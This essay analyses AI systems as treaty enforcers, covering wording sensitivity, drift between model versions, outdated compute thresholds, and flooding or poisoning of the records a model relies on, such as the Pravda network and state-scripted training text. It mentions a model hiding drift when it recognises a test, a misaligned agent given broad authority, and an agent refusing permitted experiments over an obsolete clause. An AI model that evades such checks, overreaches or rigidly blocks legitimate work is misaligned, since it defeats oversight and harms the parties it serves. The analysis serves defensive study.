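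These results overstate the problem for a present-day enforcer. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and even GPT-4 is now several generations old. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered, would also confuse people. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, there was full agreement in only a third of cases.

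More recent evidence is milder. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote complaints in the styles of different people and had models decide on a remedy. When the rewriting left the facts intact, GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint 4.7% of the time.

Engineers can freeze the exact wording of an instruction so that later rewording doesn't change the result, but this would not show that the wording was neutral. Under the simplest wording in the insurance study, three of the models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, which made them perfectly consistent but useless. States that know how much phrasing matters will bargain as hard over the instruction as over the treaty.

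### Keeping one model

If the parties rent their model from a company, they may not be able to keep using the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rented model can change while its name stays the same. The provider may change how it delivers the model, or it may replace the model with another. In both cases, an earlier audit no longer describes the system in use, and the parties can't tell this from the audit itself.

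In a similar case, the provider restricted access to one of the models partway through the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay grading. The researchers noticed within hours because they were regularly sending the models a fixed set of test questions with randomness set to zero.

The parties could hold the model's weights and the surrounding software themselves. They would then have to keep aging software running on new hardware and defend a model that never changes against opponents with years to study its weaknesses.

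An unchanged model does not always give the same answer to the same question. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini repeated its earlier decision on identical text 97.2% of the time, and the researchers detected no drift. At that rate, an agent that made 100,000 decisions a year would change about 2,800 of them on a rerun. Answers to harder questions may be less stable. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) repeatedly tested leading models of the time on 500 difficult disputes from real court cases, using identical wording each time. Even with temperature set to zero, the models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win.

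Even if the stored model stays fixed, the facts of disputes keep changing. Six years after signing, laboratories will use methods the model has no words for. Somebody has to describe those methods in older language, and the description may decide the case. The same work could be described as "An AI system summarized the results and a researcher reviewed them," which sounds like supervision, or as "A researcher skimmed one page about four thousand experiments," which does not. If a newer model writes the descriptions, it brings later usage back into the case.

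### Replacing it

The parties will eventually want a newer model, which may read the same clause differently even though no state has done anything. The best measurements of this come from outside law. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how older and newer models rated the same research papers for acceptance. When told that about 30% of submissions get in, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection, and none went the other way.

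The researchers then checked whether the instructions caused the difference. Changing the prompt moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. In this task, the choice of version mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Two Gemini versions also differed, accepting 92% and 29% of the papers under one of the prompts.

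*LLM Judges as Raters* supports the same conclusion. It compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer model graded clearly more strictly or more leniently than the older one. The direction varied, even within one company's models, so no standard adjustment could correct for it.

Grading papers and essays differs from interpreting treaties, and a precisely defined clause should leave less room for a new model to change the reading. But whether supervision is "meaningful" is a matter of degree, much like whether a paper is good enough to publish. An upgrade could put several states in breach overnight, or clear them. The treaty's meaning would then have changed without any practice or agreement by the states, so it matters who authorizes a new version.

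As a safeguard, the parties could agree at signing on answers to several hundred imagined disputes and require any replacement model to reproduce them before it takes over. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) concerns tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, but some of its findings are relevant here. It reports a change that a single overall score would have missed because only some kinds of behavior were affected, so the parties should check results term by term. They should also test the model in the exact configuration they will use, since some configurations suppress drift that appears in others. These checks could still fail if a model recognizes the test and hides a change.

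The bank is also limited to disputes that people imagined when they signed the treaty, and better testing cannot remove that limit. Two models might agree on all of those disputes and still disagree on the first situation nobody foresaw, where the frozen meaning is hardest to establish anyway.

### When the number itself goes out of date

The ban on training runs above 10^26 operations does not raise these problems of interpretation, because any model can compare two numbers and will get the same result in thirty years. But the states chose 10^26 because of what a run of that size could produce when they signed, and developers keep finding ways to produce the same capability with less computation.

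If the computation needed falls by a factor *r* each year, after *t* years a run of 10^26 / *r*^*t* operations matches what once took 10^26. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly reduction. After four years at that rate, a developer could match the banned system with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations (10^26 / 81), just over 1% of the permitted computation.

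Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the latest estimate for training computation, Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training computation, and its estimate is the highest of these.

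| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Run that matches the old 10^26 after four years |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| MIRI | about 60-fold | 7.7 × 10^18 |

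*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a newer, lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year, which would put the matching run at 2.5 × 10^24. But Tadepalli mainly wanted to measure the computation needed to run a model, whereas the treaty limits the computation needed to train one. Tenfold is therefore the better replacement for the old threefold rate, and it makes the matching run one ten-thousandth of the limit.

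That figure is rough. Epoch AI's post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a newer design reduced the computation needed 6.3-fold relative to an older one at 10^15 operations, and 26-fold at thirty times that size. If the savings shrink as runs get smaller, dividing by ten every year exaggerates how small the matching run can be. Even at the low end of the range, though, a developer would need only a sixteenth of the original computation after four years.

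Interpretation cannot close this gap, because "10^26" has only one possible reading. An "operation" is a step of arithmetic, and the states limited how many of them a run may use. The best counterargument is that the treaty's purpose requires counting operations as "effective compute", a measure researchers often use that multiplies the actual computation by the gain in efficiency. A lawyer might argue this, but reading a multiplier into the clause would modify the treaty by adding something the states never agreed to. The enforcer would also have to choose the multiplier's size from estimates that range from twofold to sixtyfold.

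Interpretation can still help with the words around the numerical limit. For example, developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. Whether the parent's training counts toward the limit depends on what "training run" means, and a court or an enforcer could reasonably decide either way. But a developer who has better methods and no parent model would be outside the ban on any reading.

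The states therefore have to amend the limit, or it will lose its effect. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that states must lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models below it. If the computation needed to train such models keeps falling, monitoring large clusters of chips might eventually no longer catch them.

The drafters could reduce the need for amendments by writing a schedule into the treaty, such as a limit that falls threefold every year. An enforcer could apply this fixed formula as reliably as a fixed number, but the formula could also be wrong. If the true rate were tenfold, the scheduled limit after four years would be 1.2 × 10^24, while a run of 10^22 would be enough to build the system the parties feared. The limit would be more than a hundred times too high, and the states would need an amendment to correct it.

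## How could an AI enforcer follow state practice, and how could it be misled?

Engineers could instead build an enforcer that updates a term's meaning to match what states do after they sign. If all twenty states came to share a new understanding of "meaningful human supervision," the enforcer could apply it without an amendment. But it would have to reach a single decision about a rule from thousands of scattered records, and some states would gain if it got that decision wrong.

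### From a record to a rule

An AI enforcer would start by collecting records of state conduct, such as laws, licenses, inspection reports, court rulings and official statements. *Treaty-Following AI* also mentions explanatory memoranda by single states and resolutions that the parties adopt together. According to the paper, AI agents are likely to have more trouble with this fact-finding than with legal reasoning, because relevant material can be hard to locate or closed to outsiders. The paper suggests that the parties publish an authoritative digital record of this material.

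The enforcer needs to read the documents rather than rely on what its model learned about them in training. Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, tested ChatGPT and Meta AI on customary international law, which also depends on state practice. ChatGPT reported that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. When asked for evidence, it cited sources about Australia's own twelve-mile sea, and when pressed, it conceded that it had no evidence of the objection. It also named ten countries of the Global South that supposedly accepted a rule on state responsibility. Its only source for all ten was a report on equality for gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of the countries' positions on the rule.

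These were 2024 models, so their error rate is out of date. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT how it reached its answers, it described the standard legal method, even though it had not reviewed any state practice. An enforcer should therefore have to list records that a lawyer can open and check.

Next, the enforcer has to authenticate each record. The parties can keep the treaty's text in a certified repository, but *Treaty-Following AI* points out that evidence of later practice is spread over many places and is harder to authenticate. If every regulator digitally signed what it filed, an outsider could not easily forge a license. But a signature does not prove that the inspection behind the license took place, and a government can sign false records to mislead the enforcer.

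The enforcer must then attribute the record to a party, separating a regulator's decisions from a private laboratory's habits. This is harder with text from the open web, because official wording often circulates there without being labelled as official. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. More than 3.1 million documents matched, and only 12% came from a known government or news domain. An enforcer that gathered commentary from the web could mistake one government's script for many independent opinions.

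After identifying whose record it has, the enforcer classifies the reading of the treaty that the record implies. This depends on the state's reason for acting, and a model can easily supply the wrong one. ChatGPT told Deeks and Hollis that China's highest court had upheld the ban on torture by overturning two convictions based on forced confessions. They looked into the cases and found that the court may have acted mainly because someone else had confessed to the crimes. A regulator's renewal of a license can be just as ambiguous, so the enforcer needs a category for records that give no reason and should not count them for either side.

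The enforcer can then group the records by party and apply the legal test for agreement, which is not met if the parties openly disagree. If they agree on a reading that the treaty's wording allows, the enforcer has grounds to change its operative rule, subject to any approval the treaty requires. Otherwise, it keeps the old rule and stores the records, which may still help interpret a term that remains ambiguous. Either way, it should log the date, the rule and the records it relied on, so that a state can challenge the result.

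### Ten thousand records from twenty parties

In a hypothetical version of the treaty on AI research where the parties are more divided, the enforcer has collected 10,000 records on "meaningful human supervision". Two large parties, which have most of the laboratories, filed 9,000 of them, and in every one they accept a morning summary in place of prior approval. Six other parties also accept summaries. Eight have taken no position, and four have formally objected.

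| Way of counting | Calculation | Support for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every record counts once | At least 9,000 of 10,000 | At least 90% |
| Every party counts once | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Only parties with a position count | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Silent parties count as accepting | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Legal test for agreement | 4 parties object | No agreement |

If the designers told the enforcer to follow "prevailing practice" without specifying how to count, they would have left the outcome to chance.

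If an AI enforcer counts records, a party's influence depends on how many laboratories it licenses and how it divides its paperwork. A regulator that files one record per experiment will outweigh one that files a single record per laboratory, even if they do the same work. Repetition has some value, and the International Law Commission gives it weight. If the two large parties each filed 4,500 consistent decisions, their own positions would be beyond doubt, but the records would still establish the positions of only two of the twenty parties.

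Counting parties is closer to the law. While four parties object, there is no agreement, however the enforcer treats the eight silent ones. If the four withdrew their objections, the result would depend on whether the silent eight knew about the summaries and had reason to respond. The parties could make this easier to establish by requiring the enforcer to notify every government when a new reading appears in the records.

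If prior approval was the standard at signing, the enforcer would keep applying it and find eight parties in breach, including the two that do most of the research. Those two would have a strong reason to influence what the enforcer learns.

### Retraining or consulting a database

Engineers could keep the enforcer up to date by retraining its model on the latest records, or they could leave the model unchanged and have it consult a certified database for each decision. *Treaty-Following AI* considers both methods for incorporating later agreements between the parties, and notes that researchers have studied databases as a promising way to ground legal reasoning.

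Retraining mixes new records into the model's parameters with everything else it has learned. Afterwards, nobody can reliably tell which records produced a particular ruling. Errors are also hard to undo. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, explains that an operator can block a bad source when a model looks things up, but that only a full and very expensive retraining removes text the model has already absorbed. Waight and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, citing work that suggests engineers cannot easily remove such influences without damaging the model.

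An experiment by Waight and colleagues shows how retraining can change a model's judgment. They took Llama 2 13b, a small open model trained on relatively little Chinese, and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other text had a weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news described China as a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that it was not an autocracy, citing "people's democracy".

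Deciding whether a country is an autocracy is like deciding whether a morning summary counts as supervision, because both mean applying a broad term to known facts. The experiment suggests that retraining a model on one side's documents can change how it applies a term, even when nobody has given it a new definition. A larger model with more Chinese in its original training would probably need more text to shift as far.

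An AI's answers can also depend on the language of the question. In another of the group's experiments, GPT-3.5 gave substantially more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the researchers replicated the result with the newest models available when they published. If each state's agents worked in that state's official language, they might still interpret a treaty differently after being retrained on the same records.

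Retraining also gives power to whoever prepares the data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic to remove state propaganda. They argued that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, so unfiltered text would teach the model a one-sided picture. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but if Russia were a party to the treaty, the same filter might remove evidence of its position, because state media also report what a government thinks its obligations are. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, which could help developers find such text in their training data, though they would still have to decide whether to keep it.

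A database avoids several of these problems. An administrator can remove a forged license, and every agent that consults the database will stop relying on it. The enforcer can cite the records behind each decision, and a court can reconstruct what the database contained on a given day. These advantages require a closed database. A chatbot that searches the open web also looks things up when it answers, but nobody has certified what it finds.

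Even with a closed database, the model interprets the records using associations from its original training, and its search may miss the one objection that matters. Whoever runs the database could also withhold records. But an outsider can detect these faults by comparing the database with a ruling, which is much harder to do with a model's parameters. The database is therefore the better way to follow state practice, and the parties could retrain only when they are replacing the model anyway.

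### Flooding and falsifying the record

The two large parties in the example acted honestly, but their 9,000 records would dominate any system that went by quantity. Deeks and Hollis suspect that language models' answers depend more on the volume of their training text than on its source. If so, the plentiful writing of scholars and campaign groups may already outweigh the rarer statements of governments, which count for more in law. Deeks and Hollis admit they lack the data to prove this, but they point out that if models begin to influence international law, officials will have an incentive to get their own views into the training data.

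The closest real example is the Pravda network, a large group of automated pro-Kremlin websites. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concluded that the network appeared to be set up to flood language models. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In their audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gave a figure of 24%, which also included cases where a chatbot failed to respond.

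Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less of this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation, repeating them from two countries to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% referred to the network's websites, usually while casting doubt on the claims. They criticized the NewsGuard audit for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for treating chatbots that flagged a claim as disinformation the same as those that repeated it. Their study was small and took place on a single day, but its methods are easier to check than the audit's.

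Alyukov and colleagues blamed "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, leaving a chatbot to draw mostly on less reliable ones. The 34 answers that referred to the network came almost entirely from very specific questions on such topics. This is reassuring for major news stories but much less so for treaties, because few people would write about how to supervise automated AI research under one clause of one agreement. A party that published several hundred documents on the subject could supply most of the material available to a model without having to publish anything false.

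These audits tested chatbots with web search, so they mainly show what happens when a model looks things up online. The evidence about training is more mixed. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, up from 37 a year earlier. The large model it tested was too old to have learned from most of them. That model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but the lab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, which had almost 10,000 pages in the archive. Getting many pages into an archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the text.

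An enforcer that accepts only certified records would avoid most of this, but states could still influence it by submitting a large number of them. Deeks and Hollis note that states could influence a model built for the United Nations from the organization's own documents through the number and content of the documents they submit.

Counting by party greatly reduces the advantage of having many records. Suppose the 1,000 records from the smaller parties were evenly split. Adding the large parties' 9,000 would raise support for summaries from 50% to 95% of records, but only from 6 of 18 parties (33%) to 8 of 20 (40%). Each large party would have had the same effect on the count by party with a single clear record.

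Under the test for agreement, one genuine objection defeats 9,000 records of support. A state that understood this would stop flooding the record and target the four objections instead. Deleting them, or relabeling them as "unclear", would remove the main obstacle to the looser reading. A forged objection could also block a change that all twenty states wanted, and forged delivery receipts could make the eight silent states look as if they had accepted summaries.

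Ordinary mistakes could have the same effect. A system that classifies 99% of records correctly would misclassify about 100 of the 10,000, and the four objections could be among them.

As a simple precaution, the enforcer could send every government the position recorded for it and ask for confirmation before changing a rule. This would slow the process and would not stop a government from lying about its own conduct, but it would let the four objectors notice that their objections had disappeared.

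### When agents' own decisions become evidence

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests another defense against a corrupted record. The parties could agree that "subsequent practice" also, or even primarily, refers to what treaty-following agents do when they apply the treaty. The agents' many decisions would all be recorded and verifiable. The hope is that false evidence could not easily outweigh so large a record, and that agents following one another's practice would converge on a predictable reading.

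States would have to settle whether an AI agent's conduct counts as their own. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility hold a state responsible for the conduct of its organs and of those who act on its instructions or under its control. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that this rule can cover AI agents without making them legal persons, because the state supplies the computing power they run on and can stop them at any moment. According to the commission's commentary, an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", but the paper argues that the people who deploy and instruct an agent may meet that requirement.

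Even if this is correct, being responsible for an act is different from agreeing with it. A state is responsible when an official exceeds their instructions, but the official's mistake is not the state's considered view of a treaty. The paper accepts that using agents' decisions as evidence of what states believe the law is would be much more contentious. The parties could avoid this problem by writing a special rule into the treaty, but they would then be agreeing in advance to readings none of them had seen.

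The larger difficulty is that the enforcer's past readings would become evidence for its next ones. Suppose that officials have made 100 decisions about morning summaries and accepted them in 52. An enforcer that follows the majority then accepts summaries in 10,000 decisions of its own. The recorded acceptance rate rises to 99.5% (10,052 of 10,100), although no official has changed position. If the enforcer misclassified three of the original 52, the true majority was against summaries, but correcting those three entries would still leave the recorded rate at about 99.5%.

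An enforcer that copied past decisions in proportion to how common they were would be less abrupt but no more accurate. Mathematicians describe this kind of process with an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. The share of red balls always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The early draws have most of the influence. Agents that learned from one another's decisions could likewise settle on a reading that depended largely on which cases happened to come up first.

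Human courts also follow their own earlier decisions, but the losing side knows it has lost and can argue that the earlier decision was wrong, and governments can protest. Agents that follow a shared reading have no reason to object to it. If the twenty states' agents ran on similar models, they could produce a unanimous record that appeared to pass the test for agreement only because no government had yet considered the question.

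There is little direct experimental evidence on this loop. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which several models debated a problem and individual models often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading the others' reasoning. This happened even when the more competent models were in the majority. It suggests that agents that consult each other will not necessarily correct one another's errors, but a debate is much shorter than years of rulings that feed into later ones. The retraining experiment by Waight and colleagues covers another part of the loop by showing that a few thousand one-sided documents can shift a model's answers. They did not feed those answers back into training, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift would grow, level off or fade.

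*Treaty-Following AI* proposes several safeguards. Specialized agents could interpret treaties using only trusted databases, which would shield the wider system from some corrupted data. But the paper warns that when several models share one line of reasoning, one compromised model can insert a bad legal argument that the others treat as sound. The paper also proposes random audits by a certified third-party agent. These would catch a national agent that had drifted from the rest, but they would miss any drift the auditor shared, which is likely if the auditor learns from the same record. Finally, the paper would bind agents to the rulings of a human tribunal, which could decide hypothetical cases before real ones arise.

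The parties could also break the loop by labeling every decision an agent makes and giving it no weight as practice until the agent's government endorses the reading behind it. No ministry could review 100,000 decisions a year, but endorsing readings one at a time would be manageable. Officials would still need to examine a sample of the decisions, because a reading that looks harmless when stated in one sentence may have surprising results when applied to particular laboratories.

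Labeled decisions would still be useful for detecting changes in how the enforcer interprets the treaty. Engineers could keep a reference copy of the enforcer that never learns from agents' decisions, and regularly give it the same cases as the working version. If the working version accepted summaries in 60% of those cases and the reference copy in 30%, officials would know that the interpretation had changed and could look for the cause. They could not use the comparison to determine which version was right, or to find errors that both versions had from the start.

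## Should the meaning be fixed or allowed to move?

An AI enforcer would make mistakes whether it kept a treaty's meaning fixed or let it change, so states have to decide which mistakes they would rather accept. Most of the arguments come from older debates about human courts, but some are stronger when the enforcer is a machine.

### The case for a fixed meaning

Supporters of a fixed meaning usually start from consent. A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it, and in many countries the legislature has to agree too. In 1988, the US Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles on the condition that the government interpret treaties as it and the Senate had both understood them at ratification, unless Congress approved a change. If an enforcer adopted a new meaning by itself, no legislature would have voted for it.

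But a legislature can also vote for an open-ended term. If the parties meant a term's meaning to evolve, as the International Court of Justice presumed they did with *comercio*, a fixed reading departs from what they agreed. Consent is a good reason to default to the original meaning when nobody can tell what the parties intended, but not when there is evidence that they intended it to change.

A fixed meaning is also more predictable, which helps governments plan. But *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) describes a model in which more predictable treaties can end sooner. Two states join an agreement that favors one of them, and neither knows which. Payoffs arrive at random while the agreement is in force, and either state can leave at any time for a safe alternative. Each stays until it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favors the other. Vague terms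 make the states learn this more slowly, so the agreement lasts longer, while precedents speed up the learning and may end the agreement sooner.

If an AI enforcer made 100,000 consistent decisions a year, every government could learn within months whether it was winning or losing under the treaty. That isn't necessarily bad, since agreements in the model can last too long as well as end too early. But states that want a durable treaty can't rely on predictability alone.

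Another argument for fixed meaning is that states will hesitate to sign a treaty if its words might later mean something else. This matters most when one side is weaker. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of a leading AI state that promises to share the benefits of the technology. States that lag behind may fear that the leader will go back on its promise once its lead has grown. An enforcer that held the leader to the original meaning would make the promise more credible.

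A fixed meaning can also make signing harder. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon describes cooperation as a process in which states first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then face the problem of enforcing it. If the terms will bind for decades, each state has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos describes how states dealt with this question in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to stabilize the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted quotas that could change. The states settled the dispute by giving the agreement an end date and providing for renegotiation. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's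 share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

Many agreements besides those on coffee have end dates. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* found them in over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones in a random sample from the United Nations' treaty series. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that states use end dates more when the future is uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less when renegotiation is costly. States may refuse to commit at all if they expect circumstances to change what they gain.

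This research only partly supports people who want meanings to move. The coffee quotas were fixed during each agreement, and states changed them by signing a new one. The states wanted flexibility that they controlled, which is different from letting an interpreter adjust the terms while the treaty is in force.

The last argument for fixing the meaning is that it protects weaker states from powerful ones. A large state employs more lawyers, produces more practice and can make smaller states reluctant to protest. With a fixed meaning, a small state can at least point to what everyone signed. But powerful states also have the most influence over what everyone signs. A permanent coffee agreement would have preserved Brazil's 1962 position against countries that were catching up. A fixed meaning protects weaker states from losing what they have won, as in the example of sharing AI's benefits,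 but it can also keep them from gaining more.

### The case for letting the meaning move

Terms become obsolete as the world changes, and an enforcer that keeps the old meaning may defeat the purpose of the treaty. Binder cites the view that a treaty's survival can depend on a new interpretation of its terms. This is a strong argument for letting the meaning of vague terms change, but a weaker one for other terms. An unchanged meaning can often cover new facts, as Guillaume thought it covered tourists on the San Juan. And no interpretation can correct a number such as 10^26 operations once better methods have made it too high.

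New technology can also open loopholes. If a treaty bans a list of devices, a state can build one that is not on the list. Drafters can prevent much of this if they define devices by what they do. A ban on "any system that detects submarines" will cover a sensor that nobody has invented yet, without any change of meaning. But drafters sometimes do not think of this or cannot agree on it.

The best argument for letting meaning move may be that treaties are slow to amend. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory. Slovakia, which inherited the treaty when Czechoslovakia split up, defended the damming as an "approximate application" of it. In its 1997 judgment in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the International Court of Justice rejected that argument, found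 both states in breach and told them to negotiate a solution. Binder reports that the case was still pending more than 25 years later, although only two states had to agree.

In *Treaty Interpretation Under a Covenant Paradigm*, Mayer (2020) argues that text alone gives treaties too little support when relations go wrong, especially "momentous" treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons, because they are so hard to renegotiate. Mayer would have interpreters also use the parties' shared history and values, which could create new obligations over time, and the treaty would have no end date. This might rebuild trust between states that already have some, but a state that distrusts its partners would have good reason not to join a treaty whose obligations could grow and which it could hardly leave.

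Not all renegotiation is slow. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that states renegotiate investment treaties after learning about their legal and political consequences. Governments meet every year to work out their obligations under the climate treaties in more detail. But regular meetings do not guarantee strong obligations. Binder recounts that support for the fairly strict Kyoto Protocol faded, and that states replaced it with the Paris Agreement, whose obligations are broader and vaguer.

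Another argument for letting the meaning move is democratic, since an old treaty binds people who were not born when their government signed it. They can usually leave, because the typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause, but they would lose the whole treaty to escape one outdated term. However, an evolving meaning may not give later generations much control either. Binder notes that governments generally agree on new climate obligations at the yearly conferences without asking their parliaments. If an AI enforcer updated the meaning from state practice, voters could have even less say.

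### What a machine changes

People can simply ignore an outdated clause. The UN Charter still exempts some measures against the enemy states of the Second World War from its usual restrictions on the use of force. The General Assembly called these provisions obsolete in 1995, but nobody has removed them. Diplomats know that Germany and Japan are no longer enemy states in any practical sense. An AI agent that gave every clause its full original effect might conclude that the exemption still applies.

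Some of this slack has a legal basis. Binder explains that the principle of good faith prevents a party from making unreasonable demands of a partner whose circumstances have changed, and that courts may leave states some discretion in how they comply. Other slack exists only because inspectors decide that a breach is not worth disputing.

Suppose the imagined treaty on AI research requires each laboratory to deliver its monthly records on optical discs. Ten years later, nobody makes the discs. A human inspector would accept a digital file and perhaps mention the problem in a report. A treaty-following agent might refuse to start any further experiments. A long treaty has many minor clauses like this one, so a fixed meaning causes much more disruption than it did under human enforcement.

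However, slack can let inspectors overlook a powerful state's breach while pursuing the same breach by a weak one. A machine that applied the clause to every state would remove this favoritism, and the stalled experiments would give governments a reason to amend the treaty. But if amendment required unanimity, any of the twenty states could use the stalled experiments to bargain, refusing to drop the rule on discs until the others gave it something in return.

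Engineers could restore some leeway. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests adjusting how rigorously agents check their conduct and allowing for exceptional circumstances. It adds that states might overlook small differences in how each other's agents comply. But somebody would have to decide which clauses were minor, and a state could use that decision to loosen an important clause. It would be safer to give detailed clauses an expiry date, so that each lapses unless the parties renew it. The rule on discs would then lapse without anybody having to reinterpret it.

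AI could also make a treaty's meaning last much longer. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Digital storage with error correction could keep a detailed record of the goals intact. The institution could also copy its AI systems without change, so it would not have to rely on successors who understood its founding documents differently. In a dispute about what the founders meant, the institution could consult a preserved system with the original understanding.

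The claim is about what would be possible. It requires AI systems that reliably pursue their assigned goals and an institution strong enough to resist outside disruption. No treaty body comes close to meeting these conditions, but a model stored on the day of signing would be a small version of the mechanism.

*Treaty-Following AI* raises the further possibility that agents helping to develop new AI models could ensure that those models also follow the original treaty. It warns that the agents might need more access and authority than most states would grant, and that such power would be dangerous if an agent were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its government did not intend.

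This makes the argument about later generations more serious. Old meanings have tended to weaken as the people who shared them died and their records were lost, and AI could remove that limit. Lock-in is also a danger when meaning is allowed to move, because an enforcer that followed state practice could adopt a bad reading and then preserve it just as faithfully. Both dangers are reasons to give any treaty enforced by AI an end date, and they count heavily against Mayer's proposal for treaties that nobody can dissolve.

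### The dispute over "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a good test of both cases because it had no end date and governed a fast-changing technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range nuclear missiles, since a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying such defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined them as systems "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

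Negotiators knew that somebody might later build defenses from lasers or particle beams. Agreed Statement D, reproduced in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), therefore provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" were created, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

In the 1980s, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative began research on such systems, including lasers in space. On October 6, 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" their development and testing, and restricted only their deployment. This became known as the broad interpretation. Until then, the government had told Congress and US allies that Article V applied regardless of the technology used.

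*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's archive, made a serious argument for the broad interpretation, which was that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if the definition in Article II already covered future systems. Defenders of the narrow interpretation replied that the word "currently" made the list in Article II a set of examples. They also pointed out that Agreed Statement D refers to Article III, which concerns deployment at fixed sites on land, so it served a purpose without weakening the ban on systems in space.

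The negotiating record mostly supported the narrow interpretation. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the wording of Article V covered "any type of present or future components". That December an American negotiator proposed "currently consisting of" specifically to include future systems, and the Soviet side accepted it as a concession. But Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, called the legal issue "ambiguous" in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, which he wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. He recalled that the Soviet Union had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems.

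Both sides in Washington therefore claimed to be defending the original meaning. A rule that fixed the meaning would not have prevented the dispute, because the powerful state that wanted to change the meaning could claim to have discovered what it had been in 1972. An enforcer with a complete archive would probably have chosen the narrow interpretation, but much of the record was secret and represented only the American side.

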